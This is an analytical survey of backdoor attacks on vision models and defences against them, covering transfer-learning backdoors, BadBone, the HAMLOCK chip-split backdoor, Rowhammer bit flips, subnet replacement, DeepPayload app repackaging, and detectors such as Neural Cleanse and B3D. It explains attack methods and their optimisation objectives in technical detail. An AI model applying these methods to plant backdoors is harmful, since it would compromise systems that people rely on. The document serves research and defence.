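The attacker needs none of the company's data, only pictures of Anna and of other people. If the published network does something quite different from the victim's task, he also needs examples from the victim's task, such as iris scans. He can plant a backdoor for a person who may become worth impersonating years later, and everyone who adapts the network for a task that includes that person can inherit the backdoor.

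An attacker who supplies the model has to guess which layers the victim will leave unchanged, but he can influence that choice because publishers usually recommend which layers to freeze. Yao and colleagues cite tutorials by Google and Facebook that suggested retraining only the last layer. A victim who follows such advice keeps the features that the trigger imitates.

Yao and colleagues tested the attack under realistic conditions on traffic signs, irises and the faces of politicians. Of the four defences they evaluated, only retraining several layers disrupted the backdoor, and it could lower clean accuracy. That fits how the attack works, since changing the earlier layers also changes the features the backdoor relies on. Retraining many layers is hardest for companies with few images of their own, which also have the most reason to use transfer learning.

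### BadBone and prompt learning

Visual prompt learning, a newer way of adapting a model, changes none of the model's weights. The victim downloads a network, called the backbone, and trains only a prompt, which can be a border of pixels around every image. He also assigns some of the backbone's existing outputs to his own classes, so an output that used to stand for a kind of fish might now stand for cars.

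Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, put a backdoor in the backbone that activates only when an image has both a learned prompt and the trigger. The attacker can't know the victim's prompt in advance, so he imitates the victim. He freezes the backbone and trains a prompt of his own, then freezes the prompt and retrains the backbone. He repeats the two steps, because changing the backbone also changes which prompt works best. The retraining aims to

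minimise γ L_trigger + β L_task + α L_original

L_trigger rewards the model for assigning the target label to prompted images that contain the trigger, and L_task rewards correct answers on prompted images without it. L_original preserves the backbone's accuracy on the photographs it was originally trained on. The weights γ, β and α balance the three terms. Dropping L_task and L_original gave 100% attack success on CIFAR-10, but left the backbone almost useless for both CIFAR-10 classification and ImageNet.

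The backdoor had no measurable effect before adaptation. When Yang and colleagues put the trigger, a small white square, on ImageNet photographs without a prompt, the backdoored network gave the target output for 0.10% of them, the same as a clean network. About that share of the test photographs belong to the target class, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. After adaptation, the trigger worked almost every time. The table shows the results for ResNet50, a larger version of ResNet18.

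| Victim's task | Attack success after adaptation, clean → backdoored backbone | Clean accuracy on the task, clean → backdoored backbone |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.44% → 98.66% | 51.58% → 91.04% |
| Digits on house numbers | 22.96% → 99.19% | 57.91% → 93.16% |
| Satellite images of land | 10.68% → 96.92% | 75.68% → 95.48% |

The backdoored backbone is far better at the victim's task than a clean one, because the attacker has trained it on similar images. A victim who compared several backbones would probably choose it. But its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.15% to about 72%, and anyone who checked it against the published figure for ResNet50 could notice the drop.

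These results also assume that the attacker guessed the task correctly. In the main experiments, the attacker had half of the task's training images and the victim had the other half. Yang and colleagues then replaced the attacker's half of CIFAR-10 with images from STL-10, which also contains animals and vehicles, and reordered the STL-10 classes to match. With ResNet18, they report 97.64% attack success and 54.16% clean accuracy, the same accuracy as with a clean backbone.

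That success rate needs some caution, because the same figure appears elsewhere in the paper for the attack with CIFAR-10 images. A version of the attack that aims for any wrong label gives a clearer indication of how much less effective the attack is with STL-10 images. Its triggered images were misclassified 92.38% of the time when the attacker had CIFAR-10 images and 74.74% of the time when he had STL-10 images.

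The attack fails if the attacker guesses the victim's task badly. When the attacker prepared the backbone with photographs of faces labelled by gender and the victim adapted it to CIFAR-10, the trigger still produced the target label 79.26% of the time, but clean accuracy was 11.50%, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing. The victim would discard such a model, and a network this inaccurate may well give the target label to many images without any trigger.

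The form of the prompt matters less, since the attack still succeeded 97.28% of the time when the victim used a patch on the image instead of a border. The attack also depends on the victim assigning the outputs to classes as the supplier recommends, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well otherwise.

They tried six defences on CIFAR-10 models. Three were detectors:

- Neural Cleanse gave all six backdoored models an anomaly index between 1.03 and 1.45, well below its threshold of 2.
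- ABS, which looks for individual neurons that can force a label, also judged all six to be clean.
- MNTD consists of many classifiers that vote. Between 2% and 40% of them flagged the four ResNet models, but 98% and 100% flagged the two based on BiT, a network first trained on a larger set of images.

The other three defenses try to remove a backdoor. NAD retrains the backbone on clean images. On ResNet50, it left attack success at 99.10% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.04% to 81.72%. D-BR also left the backdoor in place, and it cut the accuracy of a ResNet18 to 13.94%.

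CLP, which prunes suspicious parts of the network, removed the backdoor from that ResNet18, but accuracy fell from 77.52% to 52.10%. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure. But a clean ResNet18 reaches only 54.10% with a prompt, so CLP mostly removed the extra accuracy that came with the backdoor and left the victim with roughly the accuracy of a clean model.

They say the defences failed because the backdoor stays dormant unless the prompt and trigger occur together. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) likewise describes users who scan the model, get a clean result and only then adapt it. But Yang and colleagues ran the three detectors on models that already had a learned prompt, so a detector that searches for triggers could in principle have found the missing trigger. Dormancy better explains why NAD failed, because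 NAD worked on the backbone without a prompt.

### Dividing a backdoor between model and chip

A company that trains its own model avoids dishonest model suppliers, but it may still have to hand the finished model to a chip maker. Cars, cameras and other devices often run neural networks on specialised low-power chips, many of which are designed or manufactured by outside firms. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the chip maker splits the backdoor between the model and the chip.

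The model's half only signals that the trigger is present. In the simplest version, the attacker picks one neuron in the first layer and sets its weights to zero outside a small patch, so that it responds only to that patch. The attacker then makes the trigger bright where the remaining weights are positive and dark where they are negative. If three pixels have weights of 2, −1 and 3, and brightness runs from 0 to 1, the pattern (1, 0, 1) gives the highest possible sum, 5. An all-white patch gives 4. Subtracting 4.5 from the sum leaves a positive value for the trigger and a negative one for the white patch.

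The chip contains the other half, two small circuits. The first monitors the neuron's value, and when that value indicates that the trigger is present, the second raises the target label's score above all the rest. The model's weights alone don't link the trigger to the wrong answer, so the model classifies triggered images correctly on an unmodified chip.

Amgain and colleagues tested the attack on digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. At most 0.6% of triggered images received the target label without the circuits, and all of them did with the one-neuron version. Another version, which spreads the signal over three neurons in different layers in case someone inspects the first layer, succeeded 93.0% to 100% of the time. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points. To set up the three neurons, the attacker used about 100 clean images, which a chip maker could plausibly ask for to check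 that the model runs properly.

The circuits can also combine several conditions or keep a count. A backdoor that activates only after the chip has processed a certain number of images would stay inactive through any shorter test. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) gives the example of a car in which the backdoor stays inactive until the car has travelled a certain distance.

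This attack requires much more access than publishing a model does. The attacker must be able to read and change the weights, and must also control the chip's design, its manufacture or the software that fits the model to the chip. General-purpose processors, including the graphics processors in most data centres, are outside the scope of the attack.

The evidence for the hardware half is also thinner. Amgain and colleagues used chip-design software to estimate that the circuits add at most 0.1% to the chip's area and 3.4% to its power consumption, and they argue that normal manufacturing variation hides such differences. They call the circuits undetectable, but they didn't test any method of inspecting hardware. One of them, Swarup Bhunia, later told Help Net Security that an effective defence could combine checks of the finished silicon with monitoring of the model while it runs.

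### What the supplier still depends on

Control of a model before its release helps an attacker only if someone adopts the model. An attacker on a company's data team already knows whose model he is poisoning, while someone who republishes a network may have no influence over who downloads it. A contractor is better placed than the republisher because the customer tells him what the model is for. Yang and colleagues rely on this when they argue that a supplier will often know the victim's task. They have demonstrated their attack only in the laboratory, which doesn't show how often real attackers get a malicious model adopted.

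The attacks also depend on different choices by the victim:

| Attack | What the attacker needs besides the model's weights | What the victim must do | What is known about retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN | Nothing from the original dataset | Use the model with its original labels | A new final layer removes the target label |
| Lv and colleagues | Unrelated images | Use the model with its original labels | A new final layer removes the target label |
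| Latent backdoor | Images of the target class and of similar classes | Include the target class and freeze the expected layers | Retraining several layers disrupts it |
| *BadBone* | Images like the victim's, and some of the backbone's original training data | Learn a prompt and follow the recommended assignment of classes | NAD left success at 99.10% on ResNet50 |
| *HAMLOCK* | Control over the chip, and a few clean images | Run the model on that chip | Success stayed between 89.5% and 100% |

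Neither of the last two rows involves a victim who retrains the whole network for a new task, so they should reassure an attacker less than they seem to. NAD retrained the *BadBone* backbone on ImageNet photographs, which it had already been trained on. The retraining in *HAMLOCK* used correctly labelled images of the original task and left the circuits in the chip unchanged. Even so, the three-neuron version sometimes lost some of its strength, although the paper's text claims 100% success in all settings.

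A victim who retrains every layer on plenty of data could therefore damage these backdoors more than the published tests suggest. After the download, the supplier cannot change the victim's copy to repair them unless he also controls its updates or the device that runs it.

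## How much must an attacker know to alter a model that is already deployed?

An attacker who can reach a deployed model can change it directly, without altering the training set or posing as a supplier. How much the attacker must know about the model depends largely on how freely they can write to it. An attacker who can flip only one bit in a computer's memory must know every weight, while one who can replace the whole model file needs to know little more than where images go in and answers come out.

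### Flipping bits in memory

When a program runs a model, it first copies the weights from disk into memory, where each bit is stored as a small electrical charge. Rowhammer is a way to change those bits without permission to write to them. The attacker must run a program on the victim's machine that accesses certain rows of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from cells in neighbouring rows, flipping some of the bits there. Only some cells are weak enough for this to work, and their positions differ from one memory chip to the next.

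He therefore has to work out which flips would help him, and most methods use gradients for this. For weights stored as 8-bit integers, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, score every bit except the sign bit by

|g| · 2ᵇ

Here g is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the weight, and b is the position of the bit, counting from 0. Flipping bit 6 changes the weight by 64 steps, and flipping bit 0 changes it by one. Bit 6 of a weight with a gradient of 0.03 therefore scores 1.92, while bit 0 of a weight with a gradient of 0.5 scores only 0.5. The gradient also depends on the other weights in the network, so an attacker who knows only the architecture can't calculate it. *Deep TROJ* (2024) states that the attacker must know, or be able to reverse engineer, both the weights and their location in memory.

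*DeepHammer* (2020) used this kind of ranking to ruin a model's accuracy. It ranked bits by gradient and searched among those that the machine's memory could actually flip. Planting a backdoor is harder because the model must still classify ordinary images correctly. According to Roy and colleagues, two early methods, TBT and ProFlip, needed 84 and 12 flips respectively to backdoor a small network trained on CIFAR-10, and neither was limited to bits that real memory can flip. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021), Tol, Islam and colleagues used Rowhammer to plant a backdoor on actual hardware, which they describe as the first such demonstration.

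### A backdoor from one bit

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of bit flips needed to one with an attack called OneFlip. It targets full-precision models, which store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. The effect of a flip depends heavily on which bit changes. One flip turns 0.75 into 1.5, another into 0.875, and a third into about 2.5 × 10³⁸, which would wreck the model.

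The attacker chooses a last-layer weight that connects a feature to the target label and that a single bit flip can raise to between 1 and 2. The attacker then computes a trigger that makes this feature very large. Suppose the feature is normally 0.1 and the flip raises the weight from 0.75 to 1.5. On an ordinary image, the feature's contribution to the target's score rises from 0.075 to 0.15, which rarely changes the answer. If the trigger raises the feature to 10, the contribution is 15. The feature adds less to the other labels' scores because their weights for it are smaller.

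Li, Meng and colleagues gave the attacker the architecture, all the weights and 1,024 clean images, but none of the training data. On four datasets, including ImageNet with a Transformer, the attack success rate was between 99.33% and 99.96%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.003 to 0.16 percentage points. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a similar single-bit attack on quantised models, which store their weights as small integers.

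Some of this success may come from the trigger rather than the flip. In the example above, the trigger would add 7.5 to the target's score even with the original weight, so on some images it could work as an ordinary adversarial example. Roy and colleagues measured this effect for their Rowhammer attack, which also computes its trigger from the victim model. With no weights changed, the trigger produced the target label 49% of the time on a full-precision network and 62% on a quantised one.

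OneFlip also depends on conditions unrelated to the model. According to the project's list, *What Are the Prerequisites?*, an attacker needs access to the same physical computer, memory vulnerable to Rowhammer, white-box knowledge of the model, and a way to submit images with the trigger. Li, Meng and colleagues tested two desktops, one with DDR3 memory and one with DDR4, and found 22,918 cells they could flip. Their results don't cover the newer DDR5. Error-correcting memory makes Rowhammer harder, but they note that it is uncommon in consumer machines. Servers normally have it, although other researchers have carried out Rowhammer attacks on Intel servers with error correction on.

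A useful flip may also come with unwanted ones, because hammering a row disturbs every weak cell in it. Roy and colleagues tested OneFlip on three DDR4 memory modules from different manufacturers. On ResNet-20, it worked well with the module that had the fewest weak cells, but with the module that had the most, it succeeded only 66.7% of the time and clean accuracy fell from about 90% to 64.2%. On VGG16, clean accuracy fell from 93.34% to 75.2%, 52.5% and 66.7% on the three modules, losses that an owner would soon notice.

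This comparison may somewhat understate OneFlip's performance. Roy and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and they gave both attacks the same trigger size and position, although OneFlip normally optimises how its trigger covers the image. Still, the result fits the physics of Rowhammer and suggests that the near-perfect published figures apply to favourable memory chips.

*ROBBIN*'s remedy is to map the weak cells of the particular memory module first, then choose which parts of the model should sit on which cells so that all the resulting bit flips together produce the backdoor. This gave a success rate of about 90% on all three modules and kept clean accuracy above 83%. However, the attacker must now know the victim's memory in detail as well as the exact weights, and the small network still loses around five points of accuracy.

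The attack also depends on where the weights are stored. A separate graphics card usually holds them in its own memory, which a program hammering the computer's main memory can't reach. In many ordinary computers, though, the graphics processor shares main memory. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) reports attacks on models running on such a machine, with an average success rate of 88.9% and 86.3% clean accuracy. The attacker knows the published model and the software that runs it, and has to pause that software at two precise moments. An ordinary Linux user can normally pause only their own programs, so this attacker needs more control over the machine than a shared account provides.

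### Overwriting a narrow path

*Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) examines whether an attacker can insert a backdoor without knowing the model's weights. In its subnet replacement attack, the attacker knows only the architecture, has a small number of unlabelled images similar to the victim's, and can overwrite some of the weights.

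Each layer of a convolutional network computes many patterns side by side, called channels, and large networks usually have more channels than they need. The attacker picks a path through the network that is often just one channel wide. Before the attack, he trains a tiny network of the same shape to

minimise the average of s(x)² + λ (s(T(x)) − a)²

s is the tiny network's output, T(x) is the image x with the trigger added, and a is a large number. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The tiny network learns to output about 0 for ordinary images and about a for triggered ones.

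The attacker then overwrites the chosen path with the backdoor's weights, sets the connections between the path and the rest of the model to zero, and links the path's output to the target label. Suppose the original model scores a photograph 8 for "car" and 2 for "bird". When the trigger is present, the path adds 20 to the "bird" score, raising it to 22, and the model labels the photograph "bird". The attacker doesn't need to know how the model recognises cars, because the new path doesn't depend on that part of the network. The path's output only has to be larger than any score the model is likely to produce by itself.

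The table shows the median of ten attacks on each architecture. On CIFAR-10, each attack was on a separately trained model. On ImageNet, each attack replaced a different randomly chosen path in the same published model.

| Victim model | Dataset | Attack success rate | Loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 0.24 |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | 99.66% | 0.64 |
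| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 99.74% | 3.45 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 99.65% | 9.37 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 99.92% | 1.28 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 100.00% | 5.68 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 99.91% | 13.56 |

An attacker who doesn't know the weights can still install a backdoor that works almost every time, but the model loses some accuracy. Qi and colleagues report in their introduction a loss of only 0.02 points for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, but that is one of the better cases. The loss is largest in narrow networks such as MobileNetV2, where a single channel accounts for more of the computation. This is a problem for the attacker because MobileNetV2 is designed for phones, and Qi and colleagues argue that ordinary users' devices are the easiest place to tamper with a model.

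Some paths affect the model's output much more than others. An attacker who knew the weights could look for one that the model hardly uses, but this attacker has to choose blindly. Qi and colleagues assume that he doesn't look at the weights, even though someone who can overwrite a file can usually read it. They argue that a malicious script may be able to write a fixed set of numbers on many people's devices, but is much less likely to be able to run each victim's model and calculate gradients there.

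*Subnet Replacement* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, tested this idea on ten VGG16 models trained separately on CIFAR-10. Before the attack, the trigger produced the target label for 0.77% of images, so this trigger, unlike the one in *ROBBIN*, does almost nothing without the backdoor. After the attack, it produced the target label for 96.01% of images, and clean accuracy fell by 0.31 points on average. The attack is most useful when victims have trained their own weights for a common architecture. If they all run the same downloaded model, the attacker can download it too and prepare the changes with full knowledge of the model.

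For the physical tests, Qi and colleagues trained the tiny network on triggers with simulated changes in size, angle, position and brightness. They then photographed a real trigger beside everyday objects such as a keyboard, a T-shirt and a photocopier. The attacked model gave the target label to all twelve triggered photographs they show, with 100.00% confidence in eleven and 63.96% in the other, where the trigger was visible only through a beer glass. They present these as typical examples and don't give a success rate, so the photographs show that a printed trigger can work under varied conditions but not how often it fails.

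### Adding a separate detector

DeepPayload leaves every weight of the victim model as it was. Li, Hua and colleagues add a second branch that runs beside the model and consists of a small trigger detector and a switch. Neural networks have no instruction for "if", so they build the switch from multiplication and addition:

output = m · t + (1 − m) · F(x)

F(x) is the original model's answer and t is the attacker's. The value m is 1 if the detector finds the trigger and 0 otherwise, so the user receives either the attacker's answer or the unchanged original.

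The attacker can train the detector before choosing a victim. Li, Hua and colleagues pasted five photographs of a trigger object onto about 13,000 public images at different sizes, angles and brightness levels. To insert the branch, the attacker must decode the file format, find the model's input and output, and know what the output means. A face authentication app, for example, turns a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the owner's. The attacker can get the owner's list by running the extracted model on a photograph of the owner, without understanding how the model computes it.

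The summary of *DeepPayload* says that the backdoor can be triggered "with a success rate of 93.5%". This figure is the detector's accuracy on photographs with and without the trigger, so it also counts the times when the detector correctly ignored an ordinary photograph. The share of triggered photographs that it recognised, called recall, is the closer equivalent of an attack success rate. The researchers measured both on photographs that 30 users took indoors, outdoors and of people:

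| Trigger | Triggered photographs recognised | Accuracy on all photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a phone screen | 89.3% | 93.5% |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 81.0% |
| Handwritten letter T | 58.1% | 78.5% |

The icon's percentages correspond to 75 of 84 triggered photographs and 84 of 86 ordinary ones, for a total of 159 correct decisions out of 170, or 93.5%. The headline figure is also for the best of the three triggers. The handwritten letter, which would attract less attention than a bright warning sign, worked in only 44.8% of the indoor photographs.

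A failed attempt may not matter much to an attacker standing in front of a camera, who can move the object closer or change its angle. It matters more on the road, where a passing car might photograph a sticker only a few times.

Because the branch leaves the original model intact, clean accuracy falls only when the detector raises a false alarm. Li, Hua and colleagues inserted the icon detector into five networks and measured accuracy losses of 0.9 to 1.4 points on 2,000 ImageNet images. MobileNetV2 lost 1.1 points, compared with a median of 13.56 for subnet replacement. The branch added less than two milliseconds to each network's running time.

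### What happened in 116 apps

To find real apps they could alter, Li, Hua and colleagues then collected 43,507 Android apps from Google Play, of which 116 contained a model in one of two common formats. Their program unpacked each of these apps, added the branch to the model and repacked the app. In 54 cases (46.6%), the altered app still ran normally. Twenty-one of these 54 apps, including some for payments, banking and parental control, had more than 100,000 downloads.

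The other 62 failed for these reasons:

| Reason for failure | Apps |
|---|---|
| The app detected or resisted repackaging | 34 |
| The program couldn't decode the model | 18 |
| The model didn't take colour images as input | 8 |
| The model used an incompatible type of number | 2 |

Only the 34 apps in the first row had a defence that worked. The attack failed on the remaining 28 because of limitations in Li, Hua and colleagues' program, which they expect an attacker could overcome with more work. If so, up to 82 of the 116 apps were open to this kind of change.

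However, "success" here means that the app didn't crash. The researchers demonstrate the backdoor working in three apps. One app identified a 20-euro note with a handwritten mark as 500 Hungarian forints, so someone could use the mark to cheat a blind user who relies on the app.

The study doesn't show that an altered app ever reached a user. Repackaging changes only the attacker's copy, which he would still have to persuade someone to install. Android won't accept an update signed with a different developer's key, so the altered copy can't overwrite the original on a phone. Li, Hua and colleagues mention other routes, such as intercepting a model while an app downloads it or using a malicious app to change a model in shared storage, but they didn't measure how many apps were open to these. The apps also date from 2021 or earlier, so the 46.6% is a poor guide to how many are vulnerable today.

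### Trading knowledge for control

Taken together, these attacks suggest that an attacker can manage with less knowledge of the model if he can change more of it:

| Attack | What the attacker must know | What he must be able to change | Loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneFlip | Architecture, exact weights and the weak cells in the victim's memory | One bit in memory | 0.003–0.16 in the original tests, up to about 41 in *ROBBIN*'s |
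| Subnet replacement | Architecture and the order of the labels | A chosen path of weights, under 0.05% of VGG16 | 0.24–13.56 (medians) |
| DeepPayload | File format, input, output and the meaning of the output | The structure of the model file | 0.9–1.4 |

A smaller change requires more knowledge of the model because it relies more on what the model already computes. Flipping one bit can change the model's answer to the target label only if the attacker finds a feature that a trigger can amplify and a weight that connects it to that label. The subnetwork includes its own feature detector but still needs a place inside the model. DeepPayload supplies the whole backdoor and uses the original model only to answer when the trigger is absent.

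However, an attacker with more control doesn't always need less knowledge. In HAMLOCK, the chip maker controls the hardware but still has to read and edit the model's weights.

An attacker who knows less about the model also leaves more evidence of the change. DeepPayload adds operations that someone could spot by comparing the file with the original architecture, and Li, Hua and colleagues suggest scanning models for strange structures. Subnet replacement keeps the architecture but leaves an isolated path with many zeros around it. OneFlip changes one weight to an unremarkable value.

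### Why not change the answer directly?

An attacker with this much access may not need a backdoor. Someone who can repackage a banking app can rewrite its code to accept any face or to send them the user's password. Rowhammer can also break the protections that separate one program from another, so an attacker who can use it might prefer to take over the whole machine.

This objection is largely right for the repackaged apps, because the attacker controls the code as well as the model and could more easily put DeepPayload's detector and switch into ordinary code. Putting the backdoor in the model mainly helps him hide it. Li, Hua and colleagues submitted their altered apps to VirusTotal, which runs many virus scanners on a file, and none reported a problem. They attribute this to scanners looking for suspicious code, whereas their attack changes no code. But they don't report submitting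 the same backdoor written as code, so the result doesn't show how much hiding it in the model helped.

The objection is weaker when the attacker can write to the model but not to the code. An app might verify its own program but load a model from shared storage, or download one separately so that the developer can update it more often. The attacker can then control only the model's output, and a backdoor lets him do so selectively. If he made a smart camera miss every intruder, the owner would find out at the first test, whereas a backdoored camera misses only people who carry the trigger.

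An attacker who installs a backdoor also needs access only once. Afterwards, anyone with the right object can activate it, even on a device with no network connection. Code that overrides the model's answer could do this too, but if the program's code is unmodified, a wrong answer looks like an ordinary vision-model mistake, and an investigator might blame poor lighting and never examine the weights.

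### Checking that the model is unchanged

Owners of deployed models have an advantage over people who download models from strangers, because they know what the correct file looks like. A developer can compute and sign a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The app recomputes the hash before loading the model and stops if it doesn't match the signed one. This check blocks subnet replacement and DeepPayload equally well when they alter the file, and knowing the weights doesn't help an attacker get past it. It can't detect a backdoor that was in the model before the developer signed it.

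Qi and colleagues remarked in 2022 that deep learning practitioners seldom took file checks seriously, though they gave no survey evidence. Li, Hua and colleagues recommend signature checks, encryption of the model file and storage in secure hardware. Encryption alone gives weaker protection, because the app has to decrypt the model to use it, and an attacker who controls the device may be able to copy it then.

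The check has to be somewhere the attacker can't change. If he can rewrite the app, he may be able to remove the check or replace the expected hash with that of his own file. An app that checks only its own package can miss changes made to the model outside it. Li, Hua and colleagues point out that even the 34 protected apps might be open to attackers who reach the model through storage, memory or the network.

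A file check also can't detect changes made after it runs. On their own laboratory machines, Qi and colleagues altered weights while a program was loading them, so the file on disk stayed clean. Rowhammer attacks change only the copy in memory. An auditor who tests a fresh copy loaded from disk will find nothing wrong, because reloading the model restores the original weights, as Roy and colleagues explain.

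The owner can remove such a backdoor by restarting the service. Restarting every night would limit the backdoor to a day, although an attacker who had already mapped the weak memory cells could repeat the attack with much less work. To detect the change, the owner would have to keep checking the weights in memory while the model runs. Qi, Zhu and colleagues doubt that fast systems can easily do this for large models.

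Another defence is to keep the weights away from weak memory cells. When Roy and colleagues did this with ResNet-20 on one of their modules, clean accuracy returned to 91%. The trigger worked only as often as it had before anyone changed a weight, so the defence removed the backdoor but not the trigger's adversarial effect. It requires a complete map of each module's weak cells, and it makes part of the memory unavailable for weights (7.1%, 36.7% and 60.9% on the three modules they tested).

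## How does the defender's access to the model change what can be detected?

The defender's access to a model doesn't depend on the attacker's. A company that trains its own model can examine every training image and every weight, while a customer of an online service sees only the model's answers.

Defenders also differ in what they can change, which limits what they can do about a backdoor once they find it:

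| Defender | Can inspect | Can change | Can look for a backdoor by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who trains the model | Training data, code and weights | All of these | Searching the training data for unusual images |
| User of a downloaded model | Weights | Weights | Reconstructing the trigger with gradients |
| Customer of a hosted service | Answers to queries | Only the images they submit | Reconstructing the trigger from queries, or comparing answers with those of known models |

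Only the developer can search the training data for poisoned images. Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, finds the direction in which the network's features vary most across all the training images in a class. Poisoned images tend to stand out along that direction. *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) points out that vendors rarely release their training data, so their customers can't use such methods. It also notes that an earlier "black-box" detector needed no clean images but still required the model's gradients, so the term "black-box" is as unreliable for defenders as it is for attackers.

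### Reconstructing a trigger with gradients

Someone who downloads a model can calculate gradients from its weights. Neural Cleanse (2019) uses them to look for unusually small changes that make the model give every picture the same label. Making a model label every picture "dog" normally takes large changes to the pictures, but a small patch may be enough if "dog" is the target label of a backdoor.

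For each class c, the defender searches for a mask m and a pattern p that

minimise Σ [L(c, F((1 − m) · x + m · p)) + λ|m|]

over a set of clean images x. Each pixel has a mask value between 0, which leaves it unchanged, and 1, which replaces it with the pattern. L is low when the model F answers c, and |m| is the sum of the mask values, which measures the size of the patch. The defender follows the gradient to improve the patch, and adjusts λ to keep the patch small while it still works on more than 99% of the images.

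The defender then compares the classes' patch sizes and flags any class whose patch is unusually small. In one CIFAR-10 model that Dong and colleagues tested, nine classes had patch sizes between 30.10 and 44.82, and the tenth had 20.48. The median was 35.6, so the tenth class was 15.1 below it. The classes' median distance from that value was 2.4, or 3.5 after the usual scaling for a normal distribution. Dividing 15.1 by 3.5 gives an anomaly index of about 4.3, well above the usual threshold of 2.

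That model was clean. The suspicious mask was faint and spread over a large area, so its total was small even though it looked nothing like a real trigger. In models with a real backdoor, triggered by a 3 × 3 pixel patch, the average mask size for the target label was only 2.26.

### Reconstructing a trigger from queries

Without gradients, a defender can only try a patch and see how the answers change. Dong and colleagues' method, B3D (unrelated to the B3 attack), makes many such trials and learns from them. It stores a probability for each pixel of belonging to the mask, along with a colour for that pixel, and repeats these steps for each class:

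1. Draw 50 random masks using the current probabilities, paste the resulting patches onto some clean images and submit them.
2. Raise the probability of pixels that appeared in the more successful masks, and lower it for the others.
3. Try 50 random variations of the colours, and shift the colours towards the more successful ones.

The second step estimates the missing gradient as

(1/k) Σ ℓⱼ · 2(mⱼ − q)

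where k is the number of masks, ℓⱼ is the loss with mask mⱼ, including the penalty for size, and q is the list of current probabilities. Suppose a pixel has a probability of 0.5, and the average loss is 2 when the mask includes it and 3 when it doesn't. If half of the masks include it, the estimate for that pixel is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. Because the method moves against the gradient to reduce the loss, it raises the pixel's probability.

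Each round of B3D tests 100 patches. With a batch of 100 images, that takes 10,000 queries per round for each class, which could be expensive on a paid service. The service must also return probabilities for all classes, since B3D can't calculate its loss from the top label alone.

A defender without any clean images can use synthetic ones. For small images, Dong and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it through queries until the model assigned equal numbers of images to every class. They balanced the classes because, if the model already classified most of the images as dogs, a tiny patch would be enough to make it classify the rest as dogs too, and "dog" would look like a target label. Noise didn't work for ImageNet, so they used pictures from an image generator.

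They tested the methods on clean models and on models with BadNets backdoors. The table shows how often each method correctly judged whether a model had a backdoor:

| Dataset | Models | Neural Cleanse | B3D | B3D with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 95.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| German traffic signs | 172 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 200 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% |

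B3D did better than Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 because it wrongly flagged only 2 of the 50 clean models, compared with 8 for Neural Cleanse. Of the 150 backdoored models, Neural Cleanse missed 2 and B3D missed 3. Dong and colleagues attribute the false alarms to Neural Cleanse's fractional mask values, which B3D avoids by including or excluding each pixel entirely. On VGG16 models, Neural Cleanse did slightly better, classifying 98.5% correctly compared with 97.0% for B3D.

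In 2021, then, a defender without access to the weights lost very little accuracy, at least with small triggers. The CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign triggers covered at most 3 × 3 pixels. Even the "blended" attack was tested with a faint 3 × 3 patch, whereas Chen and colleagues had blended a picture over the whole face. A trigger that covers the whole image, such as the checkerboard, may need a large mask, and then the target label no longer stands out by its mask size. Having the weights doesn't solve this problem. Neural Cleanse missed the larger triggers of Lv and colleagues and the backdoors in *BadBone* even with access to the weights.

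In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) also use only the model's outputs, but search a broader range of trigger types. They optimise a smoothed version of the attack success rate, which can guide the search even when a small change to the trigger doesn't change any label. They report almost perfect detection across a wide range of attacks, models and datasets.

A customer who finds a backdoor in a hosted model can't retrain it, but can filter the images they send. Dong and colleagues add the reconstructed trigger to each incoming image and compare the model's outputs with and without it. If the output barely changes, the image probably already carried the trigger, so the filter rejects it. B3D's filter had an AUC between 0.981 and 0.996 on the three datasets. AUC here is the chance that a random clean image scores higher than a random triggered one, so 0.5 is no better than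 guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Recognising a backdoored model by its answers

A defender can also test a hosted model by comparing its answers with those of models known to be clean or backdoored, as MNTD and the newer *ArcGen* do. The defender trains many models of both kinds and optimises a set of artificial images so that the two groups answer differently. The defender then submits the same images to the suspect model, and a classifier scores its answers. Once the classifier is ready, this takes far fewer queries than reconstructing a trigger.

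A model's outputs depend on its architecture as well as on any backdoor, so a detector trained on only some architectures can misclassify models with others. ArcGen therefore passes the outputs through extra layers before scoring them. A second network is trained to predict the architecture from what these layers produce, while the layers are trained to make that prediction fail. Training also makes the layers' outputs more similar for models that have the same backdoor but different architectures.

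The table gives the AUC for BadNets backdoors, which is now the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one:

| Architecture of the suspect model | Used to train the detector? | Traffic signs, MNTD → ArcGen | CIFAR-10, MNTD → ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Yes | 0.886 → 0.976 | 0.706 → 0.943 |
| MobileNetV2 | No | 0.568 → 0.944 | 0.577 → 0.851 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 0.517 → 0.840 | 0.584 → 0.878 |
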